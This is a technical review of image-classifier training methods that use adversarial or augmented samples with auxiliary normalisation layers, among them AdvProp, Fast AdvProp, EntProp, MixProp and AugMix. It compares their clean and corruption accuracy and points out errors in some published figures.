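Zhang and colleagues also disputed the evidence that clean and adversarial pictures have very different distributions. In 2020, Xie and Yuille had plotted the means and variances stored in the two sets of layers and found a large gap. But each set also had its own scales and shifts, which change the signals that reach later layers and therefore the statistics computed there. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics for both kinds of picture with the same scales and shifts, the gap nearly vanished. In an ordinary network, random noise moved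 the statistics about as far as adversarial perturbations of the same maximum size did. Yet at a maximum size of 16/255, the noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the adversarial perturbations lowered it to zero, so how far a perturbation moves the statistics is evidently a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy.

The same objection applies to a measurement that Xie and colleagues offered in support of their hypothesis. They tested AdvProp networks on clean images with the auxiliary normalisation layers in place of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points on B0 and by 1.9 points on B7, which they took as a measure of the mismatch between the distributions. Swapping the layers also swaps the learned scales and shifts, so the difference in statistics may account for little of the fall.

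Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, tested separate normalisation layers on strongly augmented pictures, which also differ from the clean ones a network meets after training. They gave the augmented pictures an auxiliary set of layers and used statistics from clean training pictures alone at test time. To their surprise, this did not improve performance. They also found that the choice of normalisation parameters at test time involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Xie and colleagues had seen a small benefit from adding a third set of layers, so that AutoAugment, unaugmented and adversarial pictures each had their own. B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, but B7's stayed at 85.2%.

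Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives the network two tasks, classifying clean pictures accurately and resisting attacks, rather than two distributions, and that each task needs some parameters of its own. They tested this by sharing all the normalisation layers and giving clean and adversarial pictures separate final linear classifiers. At radius 16/255, the network had 91.4% clean accuracy with its clean classifier and 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with its adversarial one. The two classifiers behaved roughly like two sets of normalisation layers, but both figures are lower than with separate normalisation. The two-task explanation accounts for why separate parameters help, but not for why they help more in some parts of the network than in others.

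The adversarial samples may not be essential to the clean accuracy of such networks either, at least on a small dataset. In *Easy Batch Normalization*, Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov (2022) ran the attack in reverse, changing each picture to make its correct class easier for the network to recognise, and sent these easy pictures through the auxiliary layers. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, a ResNet-18 reached 93.8% clean accuracy with easy pictures and 93.6% with AdvProp, and a ResNet-50 reached 94.6% with both methods. The study doesn't compare either method with ordinary training or test on common corruptions, so it can't show that easy pictures help.

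### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens over many layers. It normally uses layer normalisation, which rescales each picture's signals using that picture alone. Clean and adversarial pictures therefore can't affect each other's normalisation statistics, so if the two-distribution hypothesis is right, a transformer should be able to train on a mixture of both without losing clean accuracy.

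Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested this prediction, first with ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 4/255. Adversarial accuracy collapsed during training with shared batch normalisation. It also collapsed or nearly collapsed with layer and group normalisation, neither of which uses batch statistics. Using separate scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images prevented this for all three kinds of layer. With batch normalisation, a network that had separate scales and shifts but shared statistics matched AdvProp on both clean and adversarial accuracy, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues later found on CIFAR-10.

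They then trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, with two versions of one small part, which they call an adapter, and varied which part this was. The attack used two PGD steps. For networks with adapters, the table gives the clean accuracy of the version trained on clean images.

| Training | Part with two versions | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
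| Ordinary | None | 0 | 82.64 |
| Adversarial only | None | 0 | 76.88 |
| Mixed | None | 0 | 82.37 |
| Mixed | Patch embedding | 591,000 | 83.51 |
| Mixed | Position embedding | 151,000 | 83.65 |
| Mixed | Layer normalisation scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.63 |
| Mixed | Classification token | 768 | 83.56 |

The patch embedding turns patches into tokens, and the position embedding encodes where each patch was in the image. The classification token is an extra learned token that the network processes alongside the image. In this version of the transformer, the final classifier doesn't use the classification token directly, so the token affects the prediction only through the other tokens.

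Mixed training with all parameters shared lowered clean accuracy by 0.27 points, even though layer normalisation prevents the two kinds of image from contaminating each other's statistics. Using two versions of a single token, less than 0.001% of the parameters, turned this loss into a gain of 0.92 points. The four adapters differ by at most 0.14 points. The location and number of the private parameters hardly matter, provided that the network receives some signal of which kind of image it is processing.

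The attack used in training still has to be good enough. Rebuffi and colleagues tried two single-step attacks with the two-token network, and clean accuracy fell to 81.3% and 81.0%, more than a point below ordinary training. Adversarial accuracy was zero. They suspect that the network had learned to resist only single-step attacks, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Single-step perturbations would then no longer challenge the network, so training on them would not improve clean accuracy. Single-step attacks did work in AdvProp at radius 1, a quarter of the radius used here, so a small radius probably avoids the problem.

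Shifting weight from the clean loss to the adversarial loss also improved clean accuracy, up to a point. Reducing the clean loss's share from 50% to 40% raised clean accuracy from 83.56% to 83.76%, and adversarial accuracy rose too.

Rebuffi and colleagues also found a gain in clean accuracy when they trained the same architecture on seven other datasets. At the best radius for each dataset, the gain ranged from 0.2 points on MNIST to 3.3 points on DMLab, a set of images from a simulated 3D environment. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 94.6% and mixed training at radius 2/255 gave 97.1%. Separate parameters don't remove the need to choose the radius, since accuracy on SVHN rose from 97.9% to 98.4% at radius 1/255 but fell to 96.2% at 8/255.

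Pyramid Adversarial Training, which Herrmann and colleagues developed for vision transformers, is an important case because its network shares all its parameters between clean and adversarial images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 trained this way had 83.14% clean accuracy, half a point above their ordinary network. The next table compares it with a "soup", a network whose classification token is a weighted average of the clean and adversarial tokens. All columns, including ImageNet-C, show percent accuracy.

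| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64 | 64.45 | 28.03 | 47.94 |
| Adversarial only | 76.88 | 55.44 | 12.35 | 55.76 |
| Pyramid, all shared | 83.14 | 67.01 | 32.72 | 51.78 |
| Token soup | 83.69 | 70.07 | 38.23 | 54.74 |

The Pyramid result shows that adversarial training can raise a transformer's clean accuracy without private parameters, unless the half-point gain came from another difference in the training recipe. Plain mixed training with shared parameters had slightly lowered accuracy, so the form of the attack or the rest of the recipe must make up for the lack of private parameters.

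The soup gives 90% of the weight to the clean token. Rebuffi and colleagues chose that share because it had the highest average over eight test sets, including those in the table, which favours the soup somewhat. Its 5.6-point lead over ordinary training on ImageNet-C is probably too large to result from this choice. They also trained a network with two classification tokens using the Pyramid attack instead of the plain ℓ∞ attack, which seems to make little difference. With the same loss weights, the best Pyramid soup had 83.62% clean accuracy and averaged 60.49% over the eight test sets, compared with 83.36% and 60.56% for the ℓ∞ attack.

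### What Fast AdvProp cuts and keeps

AdvProp's extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. Let $N$ be the cost of training on every picture once, and let $K$ be the number of attack steps. AdvProp trains on each clean picture, attacks it $K$ times and trains on the result, so an epoch costs

$$N+KN+N=(K+2)N,$$

or 7N with five steps. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, set out to bring this down to the cost of ordinary training. They kept the auxiliary normalisation layers, which they assumed were the key to the method, and cut almost everything else.

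The attack now takes a single step at radius 1. Only a share $p$ of each batch becomes adversarial, and those pictures no longer appear in clean form as well. An epoch then costs

$$(1-p)N+p(K+1)N=(1+pK)N.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $K=1$, this is 1.2N. To offset the extra 0.2N, the team reduced training from 105 epochs to 87. They also reused the attack's gradient computation. The attack starts by adding random noise to a picture and computing how the loss changes with each pixel. The same pass can compute how the loss changes with each weight, so the network trains on the noisy picture without a separate pass.

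With recycled gradients, training accuracy rose to 88.0% on adversarial pictures, compared with 73.3% on clean ones, even though adversarial pictures are designed to be harder. The attack and the training step were using the same batch, and batch normalisation leaked information between its pictures, which the network used to recognise the adversarial ones. Mei and colleagues shuffled the adversarial pictures between processors so that the two steps used different groupings, which raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%. As with the single-step attacks on transformers, adversarial pictures helped less when the network had learned a shortcut for them.

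The method needed two further corrections. The network trains on some images twice, once noisy and once adversarial, so the team halved the weight of each copy to keep those images from counting double. They also rescaled the gradients, because the auxiliary layers receive only a fifth of the images and would otherwise learn more slowly than the rest of the network. Together, the corrections raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.20%, which was no better than ordinary training, to 76.53%.

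The next table compares ResNet-50s at different budgets. Cost is relative to ordinary training. Lower corruption error is better, and the other three results are percent accuracy.

| Training | Cost | ImageNet | Corruption error | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 | 58.5 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7 | 77.0 | 52.0 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| AdvProp, five steps, 15 epochs | 1 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 31.7 | 8.6 |
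| AdvProp, one step | 3 | 77.5 | 54.3 | 39.5 | 8.6 |
| AdvProp, one step, 35 epochs | 1 | 73.9 | 59.6 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 56.4 | 38.2 | 8.3 |

Mei and colleagues label the corruption column mCE, but 58.5 is far below the 74.8 that Xie and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet-50. The accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured for that architecture implies a plain error rate of 60.8%, which is much closer. The column therefore probably contains average error rates that were not divided by AlexNet's errors.

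With full-length training, the single-step attack gave higher clean accuracy than the five-step attack but a smaller gain on corruptions. AdvProp therefore still has a trade-off between clean and corruption accuracy, like the one that appears in ordinary adversarial training when the perturbation radius changes, but both AdvProp settings beat the ordinary network on both measures.

With equal training compute, AdvProp lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points with five attack steps and 2.3 points with one. Much of that loss must come from stopping after 15 or 35 epochs, which is very short for ImageNet. The table doesn't include the opposite comparison, in which an ordinary network trains for three or seven times as long. The MixUp experiments suggest that the extra training would make little difference, since more than doubling the training of an ordinary ResNet-50 left its clean error about the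 same. AdvProp's gain in clean accuracy therefore probably doesn't come only from longer training.

Fast AdvProp keeps 0.3 points of the five-step version's 0.8-point gain in clean accuracy and about a third of its gain on corrupted images. Among deeper networks, ResNet-101 stayed at 77.8% clean accuracy while its corruption error fell from 54.7 to 51.7, and ResNet-152 rose from 78.3% to 78.6% while its error fell from 52.3 to 49.8. The clean gains are small and might not hold with other random seeds, but none of the three networks showed a loss. The method also reduced corruption error when Mei and colleagues combined it with other augmentations, from 53.4 to 52.2 with MixUp and from 58.9 to 55.0 with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another.

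Using a larger share of adversarial pictures did not help at this training budget. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 76.0% with a third of the pictures adversarial and 75.4% with half, partly because the team had to cut the number of epochs further to offset the extra computation. A share of 11% did as well as 20%. Fast AdvProp chooses these pictures without regard to the network's uncertainty about them, whereas EntProp selects them by their prediction entropy.

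## Does it help to perturb only the samples the model is least sure of?

Fast AdvProp saves computation by perturbing a random fifth of the training pictures. If some pictures are more useful to perturb than others, choosing them deliberately should give more robustness for the same computation. EntProp (high entropy propagation) perturbs the pictures with the highest prediction entropy. Enomoto developed it after noticing that, in networks trained with AdvProp or a similar method, some clean pictures had entropy as high as the transformed ones. Enomoto inferred that high-entropy clean pictures already resemble out-of-distribution data, and hypothesised that raising their entropy would move them much further from the training distribution. Training on them through auxiliary normalisation layers would then improve both clean accuracy and robustness, according to this hypothesis.

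### How one training step works

1. Draw a mini-batch and blend its pictures with MixUp.
2. Pass the blended pictures through the network with the main normalisation layers. Compute the MixUp loss, each picture's prediction entropy, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Select the fraction $k$ of the batch with the highest entropy.
4. Perturb the selected pictures using the sign of the gradient from step 2.
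5. Pass them through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss. If the attack has more than one step, use the gradient from this pass to perturb them again, and repeat until they have had $n$ perturbations.
6. Add the main and auxiliary losses and update all the weights.

Entropy decides only which pictures to perturb. Unlike ME-ADA's search, the attack itself raises only the ordinary loss.

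The first perturbation is nearly free, because training has to compute gradients in step 2 anyway. If $N$ is again the cost of training on every picture once, the main pass costs $N$, the first auxiliary pass costs $kN$, and each of the remaining $n-1$ attack steps costs another $kN$:

$$N + kN + k(n-1)N = (1+kn)N.$$

With $k=0.2$, an epoch costs 1.2N for one attack step and 2N for five. With $k=0.6$, it costs 1.6N and 4N.

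The free gradient comes from the main layers, but the perturbed images go through the auxiliary ones, so the gradient is slightly wrong. This seems to matter little. When Enomoto replaced the free step with a standard attack at $k=0.6$, a ResNet-50's clean and corruption accuracy on CIFAR-100 each rose by about 0.2 points, while compute rose from 4N to 4.6N.

### Clean and corruption accuracy

The main comparison uses ResNet-50 on five datasets. Three are small datasets of bird species (CUB), pet breeds (Pets) and car models (Cars), with between 3,669 and 8,144 training pictures each. The networks for these three started from ImageNet weights. The baselines include *MixProp* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which passes clean pictures through the main layers and MixUp blends through the auxiliary ones, with no adversarial attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy,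 in percent.

| Method | Cost | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Pets | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | N | 79.30 / 51.01 | 81.99 / 48.37 | 92.24 / 49.97 | 90.18 / 41.07 | 76.13 / 39.57 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1.2N | 79.43 / 53.31 | 82.90 / 51.22 | 92.78 / 54.42 | 90.71 / 44.31 | 76.60 / 40.71 |
| MixProp | 2N | 81.84 / 55.55 | 83.77 / 56.80 | 93.01 / 59.84 | 91.30 / 51.13 | 77.20 / 41.79 |
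| AdvProp | 7N | 78.05 / 58.94 | 81.45 / 53.44 | 92.10 / 55.82 | 90.45 / 54.11 | 77.10 / – |
| EntProp, k = 0.2, n = 1 | 1.2N | 79.99 / 56.07 | 82.92 / 60.18 | 92.23 / 59.28 | 90.48 / 52.93 | 76.29 / 42.70 |
| EntProp, k = 0.6, n = 1 | 1.6N | 80.31 / 57.41 | 83.32 / 62.02 | 92.47 / 62.35 | 90.15 / 55.66 | 75.09 / 41.49 |
| EntProp, k = 0.2, n = 5 | 2N | 78.21 / 57.27 | 83.10 / 60.71 | 92.21 / 60.14 | 90.36 / 52.00 | 76.35 / 43.13 |
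| EntProp, k = 0.6, n = 5 | 4N | 80.62 / 60.50 | 82.65 / 64.00 | 92.15 / 66.75 | 90.21 / 52.72 | 76.47 / 44.45 |

At the setting that used the most compute, EntProp raised corruption accuracy by 4.9 points on ImageNet and by 9.5 to 16.8 points on the other datasets. Clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, 0.7 on CUB and 0.3 on ImageNet, and changed by less than 0.1 on Pets and Cars.

Two other settings lowered clean accuracy by about a point, to 75.09% on ImageNet with $k=0.6$ and $n=1$ and to 78.21% on CIFAR-100 with $k=0.2$ and $n=5$. Neither drop fits a trend, since increasing $n$ raised clean accuracy on ImageNet at both values of $k$ and increasing $k$ raised it on CIFAR-100 at both values of $n$. Enomoto trained each ImageNet network only once, so the drop there and the smaller gain at $k=0.6$ and $n=5$ could be partly chance.

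MixProp has higher clean accuracy than every EntProp setting on all five datasets, leading the best setting by 0.5 points on CUB to 1.2 on CIFAR-100. EntProp at 4N has 1.6 to 7.2 points higher corruption accuracy than MixProp but uses twice as much compute. With the same compute (2N), EntProp's corruption accuracy is 0.3 to 3.9 points higher than MixProp's, and its clean accuracy is 0.7 to 3.6 points lower. In the abstract of the EntProp paper (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2024), Enomoto claims higher clean accuracy and robustness than the baseline methods. The claim about clean accuracy is wrong if the baseline is MixProp.

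Counting passes also overstates the difference in training time. When Zhang and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, MixProp used twice as many passes as ordinary training, but an epoch took only 21% longer (198 seconds compared with 163).

EntProp also improved accuracy on other shifted versions of ImageNet. At $k=0.6$ and $n=5$, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.8% on ImageNet-R and from 7.2% to 10.9% on Stylized-ImageNet. It rose from 0% to 3.3% on ImageNet-A, but that set consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to the training of a ResNet-50 should raise its accuracy above zero. MixProp reached 3.2% on ImageNet-A.

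EntProp raised the corruption accuracy of a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-scale data and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, from 70.6% to 75.4% without changing its clean accuracy of 89.6%. For this test, Enomoto replaced auxiliary batch normalisation with auxiliary layer normalisation. With GPaCo, a different training loss, EntProp raised corruption accuracy only from 70.2% to 70.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 89.4%.

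### Errors in the combined scores

Three of the eight harmonic-mean scores that Enomoto's preprint gives for CIFAR-100 don't match the accuracies beside them. For EntProp with $k=0.2$ and $n=5$, the correct score is

$$\frac{2\times 78.21\times 57.27}{78.21+57.27}\approx 66.12,$$

but the preprint gives 66.95. For $k=0.6$ and $n=1$ the correct score is 66.96, and the preprint gives 66.12. The two entries have almost certainly swapped places. The third error favours a baseline: Fast AdvProp should score 63.80, not 64.45.

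The swap affects one of the paper's claims, that EntProp outscores MixProp when trained with 2N compute. With the correct figure, EntProp scores 66.12 on CIFAR-100, below MixProp's 66.18. EntProp was already behind on Pets, 72.80 to 72.82. It leads on the other three datasets, by 2.5 points on CUB and by less than one on Cars and ImageNet. The best CIFAR-100 score, 69.12 for $k=0.6$ and $n=5$, is correct to within rounding.

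### How much comes from MixUp

EntProp combines entropy selection, MixUp and an attack, and Enomoto tested these parts separately with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using $k=0.2$ and $n=1$.

| Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5 | 50.0 |
| Selection only | 79.2 | 51.2 |
| Selection and attack | 78.6 | 53.0 |
| Selection and MixUp | 79.7 | 54.5 |
| All three | 79.4 | 55.2 |

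Adding MixUp to selection raises corruption accuracy by 3.4 points, almost two thirds of the total gain. Adding the attack as well raises it by only 0.7 points more and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.3 points. Without MixUp, the attack adds 1.8 points, so the benefits of MixUp and the attack overlap.

Replacing MixUp with CutMix, while still using selection and the attack, raised clean accuracy to 81.4% but reduced corruption accuracy to 50.8%, hardly better than ordinary training. In this test, the blending method therefore affected the balance between clean and corruption accuracy far more than the attack did.

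The experiments lack an important baseline, ordinary training with MixUp and no auxiliary layers. Zhang and colleagues included it when they tested MixProp. For this baseline, they blended half of the pictures in each batch and used one set of normalisation layers. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, where lower mCE is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
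| Ordinary | 84.8 | 61.8 |
| MixUp | 84.9 | 56.8 |
| MixProp | 85.6 | 56.8 |
| AdvProp | 86.2 | 54.0 |

Plain MixUp gives all of MixProp's improvement on corrupted images with half as many passes. MixProp's separate layers improved only clean accuracy, by 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, they added 0.5 to 1.1 points to plain MixUp. AdvProp did better than MixProp on both clean and corrupted images with this network, but on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary training, as it was in Enomoto's experiments.

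The auxiliary layers that MixProp discards are more robust than the ones it keeps. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 with these layers, its mCE improved from 56.8 to 54.4, while AdvProp's worsened from 54.0 to 62.3. They argue that blended images are close enough to clean ones for layers trained on the blended images to work at test time. They don't report the auxiliary version's clean accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the extra robustness comes with lower clean accuracy.

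MixUp could also explain much of EntProp's advantage on small datasets. Enomoto credits selection, arguing that AdvProp overfits when it attacks every picture. But MixProp, which uses neither attacks nor selection, also beat AdvProp on corrupted pictures, by 3.4 points on CUB and 4.0 on Pets. On Cars, AdvProp attacked every picture with the same number of steps as EntProp at $k=0.6$ and $n=5$, yet it was more accurate on corrupted pictures.

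### Selection by entropy or at random

In the most direct test of selection, Enomoto left out MixUp and the attack and sent clean images through the auxiliary layers a second time, choosing them either by entropy or at random. Entropy gave a higher harmonic mean for $k$ between 0.2 and 0.7, with little difference outside that range. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because both rules select the same images at $k=0$ (none) and $k=1$ (the whole batch). Random selection also beat ordinary training once $k$ reached 0.1, so part of the gain comes from the second pass and the extra layers, whichever images are selected.

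When EntProp uses both MixUp and the attack, the closest method to compare it with is Fast AdvProp with MixUp. Both perturb a fifth of the images once and require 1.2N of training compute.

| Network, CIFAR-100 | Random: clean / corrupted (%) | Entropy: clean / corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.94 / 54.65 | 79.41 / 55.24 |
| WideResNet-50 | 80.19 / 57.16 | 80.66 / 57.30 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.74 / 57.83 | 81.46 / 58.47 |

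EntProp is ahead in every case, on average by 0.6 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 in corruption accuracy. This consistency suggests that the effect is real but small. Random selection produced about 92% of EntProp's gain in corruption accuracy over ordinary training. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because EntProp also trains on the original versions of the pictures it perturbs and Fast AdvProp doesn't.

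Perturbing every picture works as well as perturbing only the most uncertain ones. With a single attack step, a ResNet-18 had 79.52% clean and 56.66% corruption accuracy when the most uncertain 60% of pictures were perturbed ($k=0.6$), compared with 79.44% and 56.61% when all were ($k=1$). These differences are far too small to support Enomoto's conclusion that using every picture leads to overfitting. Elsewhere in the same paper, the same network at $k=0.6$ has 78.89% clean and 55.86% corruption accuracy, so two results for one setting differ by roughly ten times as much. Selection does reduce computation, from 2N to 1.6N, with no visible loss of accuracy.

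### Is entropy the cause?

Enomoto found that three other selection rules worked about as well as entropy: the cross-entropy loss, the highest class probability, and the margin between the true class and its nearest rival. Averaged over four networks, the harmonic means were 66.5 for entropy, 66.3 for loss, 66.6 for highest probability and 66.3 for margin. Loss and entropy disagree sharply on confident mistakes, so their similar results suggest that the exact measure of difficulty doesn't matter much here.

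MixUp also changes which samples are selected by entropy. Without it, at $k=0.2$, the rule keeps selecting the same minority of images and almost never selects most of the others. With MixUp, a blended image's entropy also depends on its partner, so the selections spread over the whole dataset and EntProp does not mainly train on a fixed group of difficult images. Enomoto considers this spread a benefit because the auxiliary layers train on more varied samples.

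High entropy is also not good evidence that a picture lies outside the training distribution. A clean training photograph of a dog that looks like a wolf may have high entropy. *RegMixup* (2022) reports that networks trained with MixUp tend to have high entropy on all inputs, which makes out-of-distribution pictures harder to detect. This may affect EntProp, which measures entropy with the main layers and trains those layers on MixUp blends.

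Enomoto tested the hypothesis about distance using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures by the features a network computes from them. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Measured in the features of an ordinary ResNet-18, the distance from the original CIFAR-100 images was 5.12 after MixUp, 373.93 after a PGD attack, and 383.89 after selection, MixUp and PGD together. The attack alone accounts for 97% of the combined distance. PGD is designed to change a network's output while barely changing the visible image, so a large feature distance doesn't show that the images look like fog, blur or any other real shift.

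Distance is also a poor guide to robustness. In the ablation, MixUp supplied most of the gain in corruption accuracy although it barely moved the pictures by this measure, while the attack moved them a long way and added 0.7 points. Entropy separation is a poor guide too. With $k=0.2$ and five attack steps, the entropies of the clean and perturbed pictures separated completely, as the hypothesis requires, but the ResNet-18's corruption accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 55.2% for a single step.

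Enomoto's comparison of attacks gives the hypothesis slightly more support. On a ResNet-50, corruption accuracy was 60.5% with PGD, 55.9% with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which aims directly at misclassification, and 58.3% with TRADES, which pushes the perturbed prediction away from the clean one. Enomoto attributes the lower accuracies to smaller increases in entropy, but these attacks also differ from PGD in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

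EntProp doesn't make a network resistant to attacks. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had 6.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack after ordinary training and 4.7% after EntProp with $k=0.2$ and $n=1$. Accuracy was 10.5% with selection and the free attack but no MixUp, and 4.1% with selection and MixUp but no free attack. MixUp, the component that helped most on corrupted images, lowered adversarial accuracy.

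No one appears to have independently replicated EntProp. Its gains in corruption accuracy are large and recur across architectures, so the full method probably works on CIFAR-100 and the small datasets. The evidence that the gains come from selecting samples by entropy is much weaker.

### Other ways to choose the samples

Work on related methods also suggests that choosing training samples can help, though not necessarily by picking the hardest or most uncertain ones. *Data-Efficient Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that trains on all of CIFAR-10 but augments only a chosen 30% of it. The method achieved 75% of the accuracy gain from augmenting everything and trained 3.43 times as fast. The chosen subsets did better than random subsets and the samples with the highest loss.

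Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, found that augmenting part of a dataset can be better than augmenting all of it. Their method, TADA, groups the network's outputs into two clusters after a few epochs and selects the one with the higher average loss. A diffusion model then generates new versions of the pictures in that cluster. Augmenting 30% to 40% of the data this way raised clean accuracy by up to 2.8 points on CIFAR and ImageNet-type datasets. Clustering also worked better than choosing pictures by their loss or by whether the network misclassified them.

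Repeating the difficult pictures more than once without changing them lowered accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model in which each picture contains random noise and one useful feature, which the network learns either quickly or slowly. Exact copies strengthen the slow features but repeat the same noise, so the network also learns the noise. Synthetic versions keep the feature and replace the noise. EntProp may avoid this problem because it shows its selected pictures only one extra time per epoch, and in altered form.

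Selecting uncertain samples can also favour mislabelled pictures. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) examined this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both unusual and mislabelled pictures. Without augmentation, the network gave both groups similarly low probabilities. Extra augmentation of the uncertain pictures separated the two groups throughout training, apparently because it helped the network learn the unusual pictures without memorising the wrong labels. Standard augmentation separated them less well, and only for part of training.

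Training on fewer samples does not necessarily reduce robustness. *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that ResNet-50s trained on selected ImageNet samples matched or outperformed those trained on the full dataset when tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and another set of difficult images. The gains appeared when the method kept a larger share of the samples.

It may be best to measure entropy after the attack. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains a small network to learn from a larger, attack-resistant teacher. It weights each sample by the teacher's entropy on a picture perturbed to fool the small network. On CIFAR-10, this gave higher adversarial accuracy than weighting by entropy on clean pictures, which does not show how the teacher responds to the perturbation. EntProp measures entropy before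 the attack. Measuring it afterwards would require perturbing every picture, which would remove much of the saving from perturbing only some. The result also concerns adversarial accuracy, not robustness to distribution shift.

Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *ActiveAugment*, apply uncertainty to a different choice. They keep every training picture and select which distortion to apply to it. For picture $i$ and distortion $k$, the score is

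$$s_{ik}=\frac{d_{ik}}{\bar d_k}\,u_{ik},$$

where $u_{ik}$ is the network's uncertainty about the distorted picture, $d_{ik}$ is how far the distortion moves its features, and $\bar d_k$ is the average movement for that distortion across the batch. The network trains on the original picture and on the version with the highest score.

The measure of uncertainty mattered much more here than in EntProp. Entropy and the margin between the two most probable classes were among the best of eight scoring rules, while choosing the version with the lowest top probability did consistently poorly. That rule tended to select Gaussian blur, which barely changed the features. Its poor performance is surprising, because entropy and top probability rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes and in similar orders when there are more. The way the rule combines with the feature distance may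 be responsible.

ActiveAugment beat three standard augmentation methods on test images altered with the same kinds of distortion as in training. When Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi withheld one kind from training and tested on it, the gains were smaller. Their method also adds a loss that pulls images of the same class together, which the three standard methods lacked, so selection may not explain the whole advantage. Each dataset had only 1,000 images, with 100 in the clean test set. Each test image therefore accounts for one percentage point of clean accuracy, so a loss as small as those in the EntProp experiments would be very hard to detect.

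## Do augmentations chosen to be hard beat augmentations chosen at random?

EntProp and ActiveAugment use the network's uncertainty to choose which pictures to distort, or how. A simpler alternative is to distort every picture at random, with distortions as varied as possible. The first approach is meant to produce hard samples, and the second varied ones. A sample is hard if the current network has a high loss on it, so its hardness changes as the network learns. It adds variety if it differs from the other training samples, whether or not the network gets it wrong. An attack may push a thousand pictures in much the same direction, which makes them all hard but adds little variety. Rotating each picture by a random angle adds variety but may cause few errors.

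### AugMix, the random baseline

AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes its samples without using the network. For each training picture $x$, it works as follows.

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as a rotation or a shift, give each a random strength, and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times, always starting from the original, to get distorted pictures $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.
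3. Draw random weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1, and a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.
4. Blend everything:

$$\tilde x = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i x_i .$$

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and blending keeps the result closer to the original. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

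The consistency loss penalises disagreement between three predictions: $p$ for the original picture, and $p'$ and $p''$ for two AugMix versions of it. If $M$ is their average, the training loss is

$$-\ln p_y+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p''\,\|\,M)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

The sum in brackets, divided by three, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when all three predictions agree. If the predictions over two classes are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), the average is (0.8, 0.2) and the divergence is about 0.28. The label is used only with the original picture, so the distorted versions affect training only through the consistency term.

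AugMix lowered the average error rate of four architectures from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 5.4% to 5.1% on clean images. On ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual schedule, and the gain in clean accuracy may depend on the longer training, as it did with MixUp.

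The next table shows what each part contributes on a wide residual network, WRN-40-2. Entries are percent error on corrupted pictures.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains, consistency loss | 11.2 | 35.9 |

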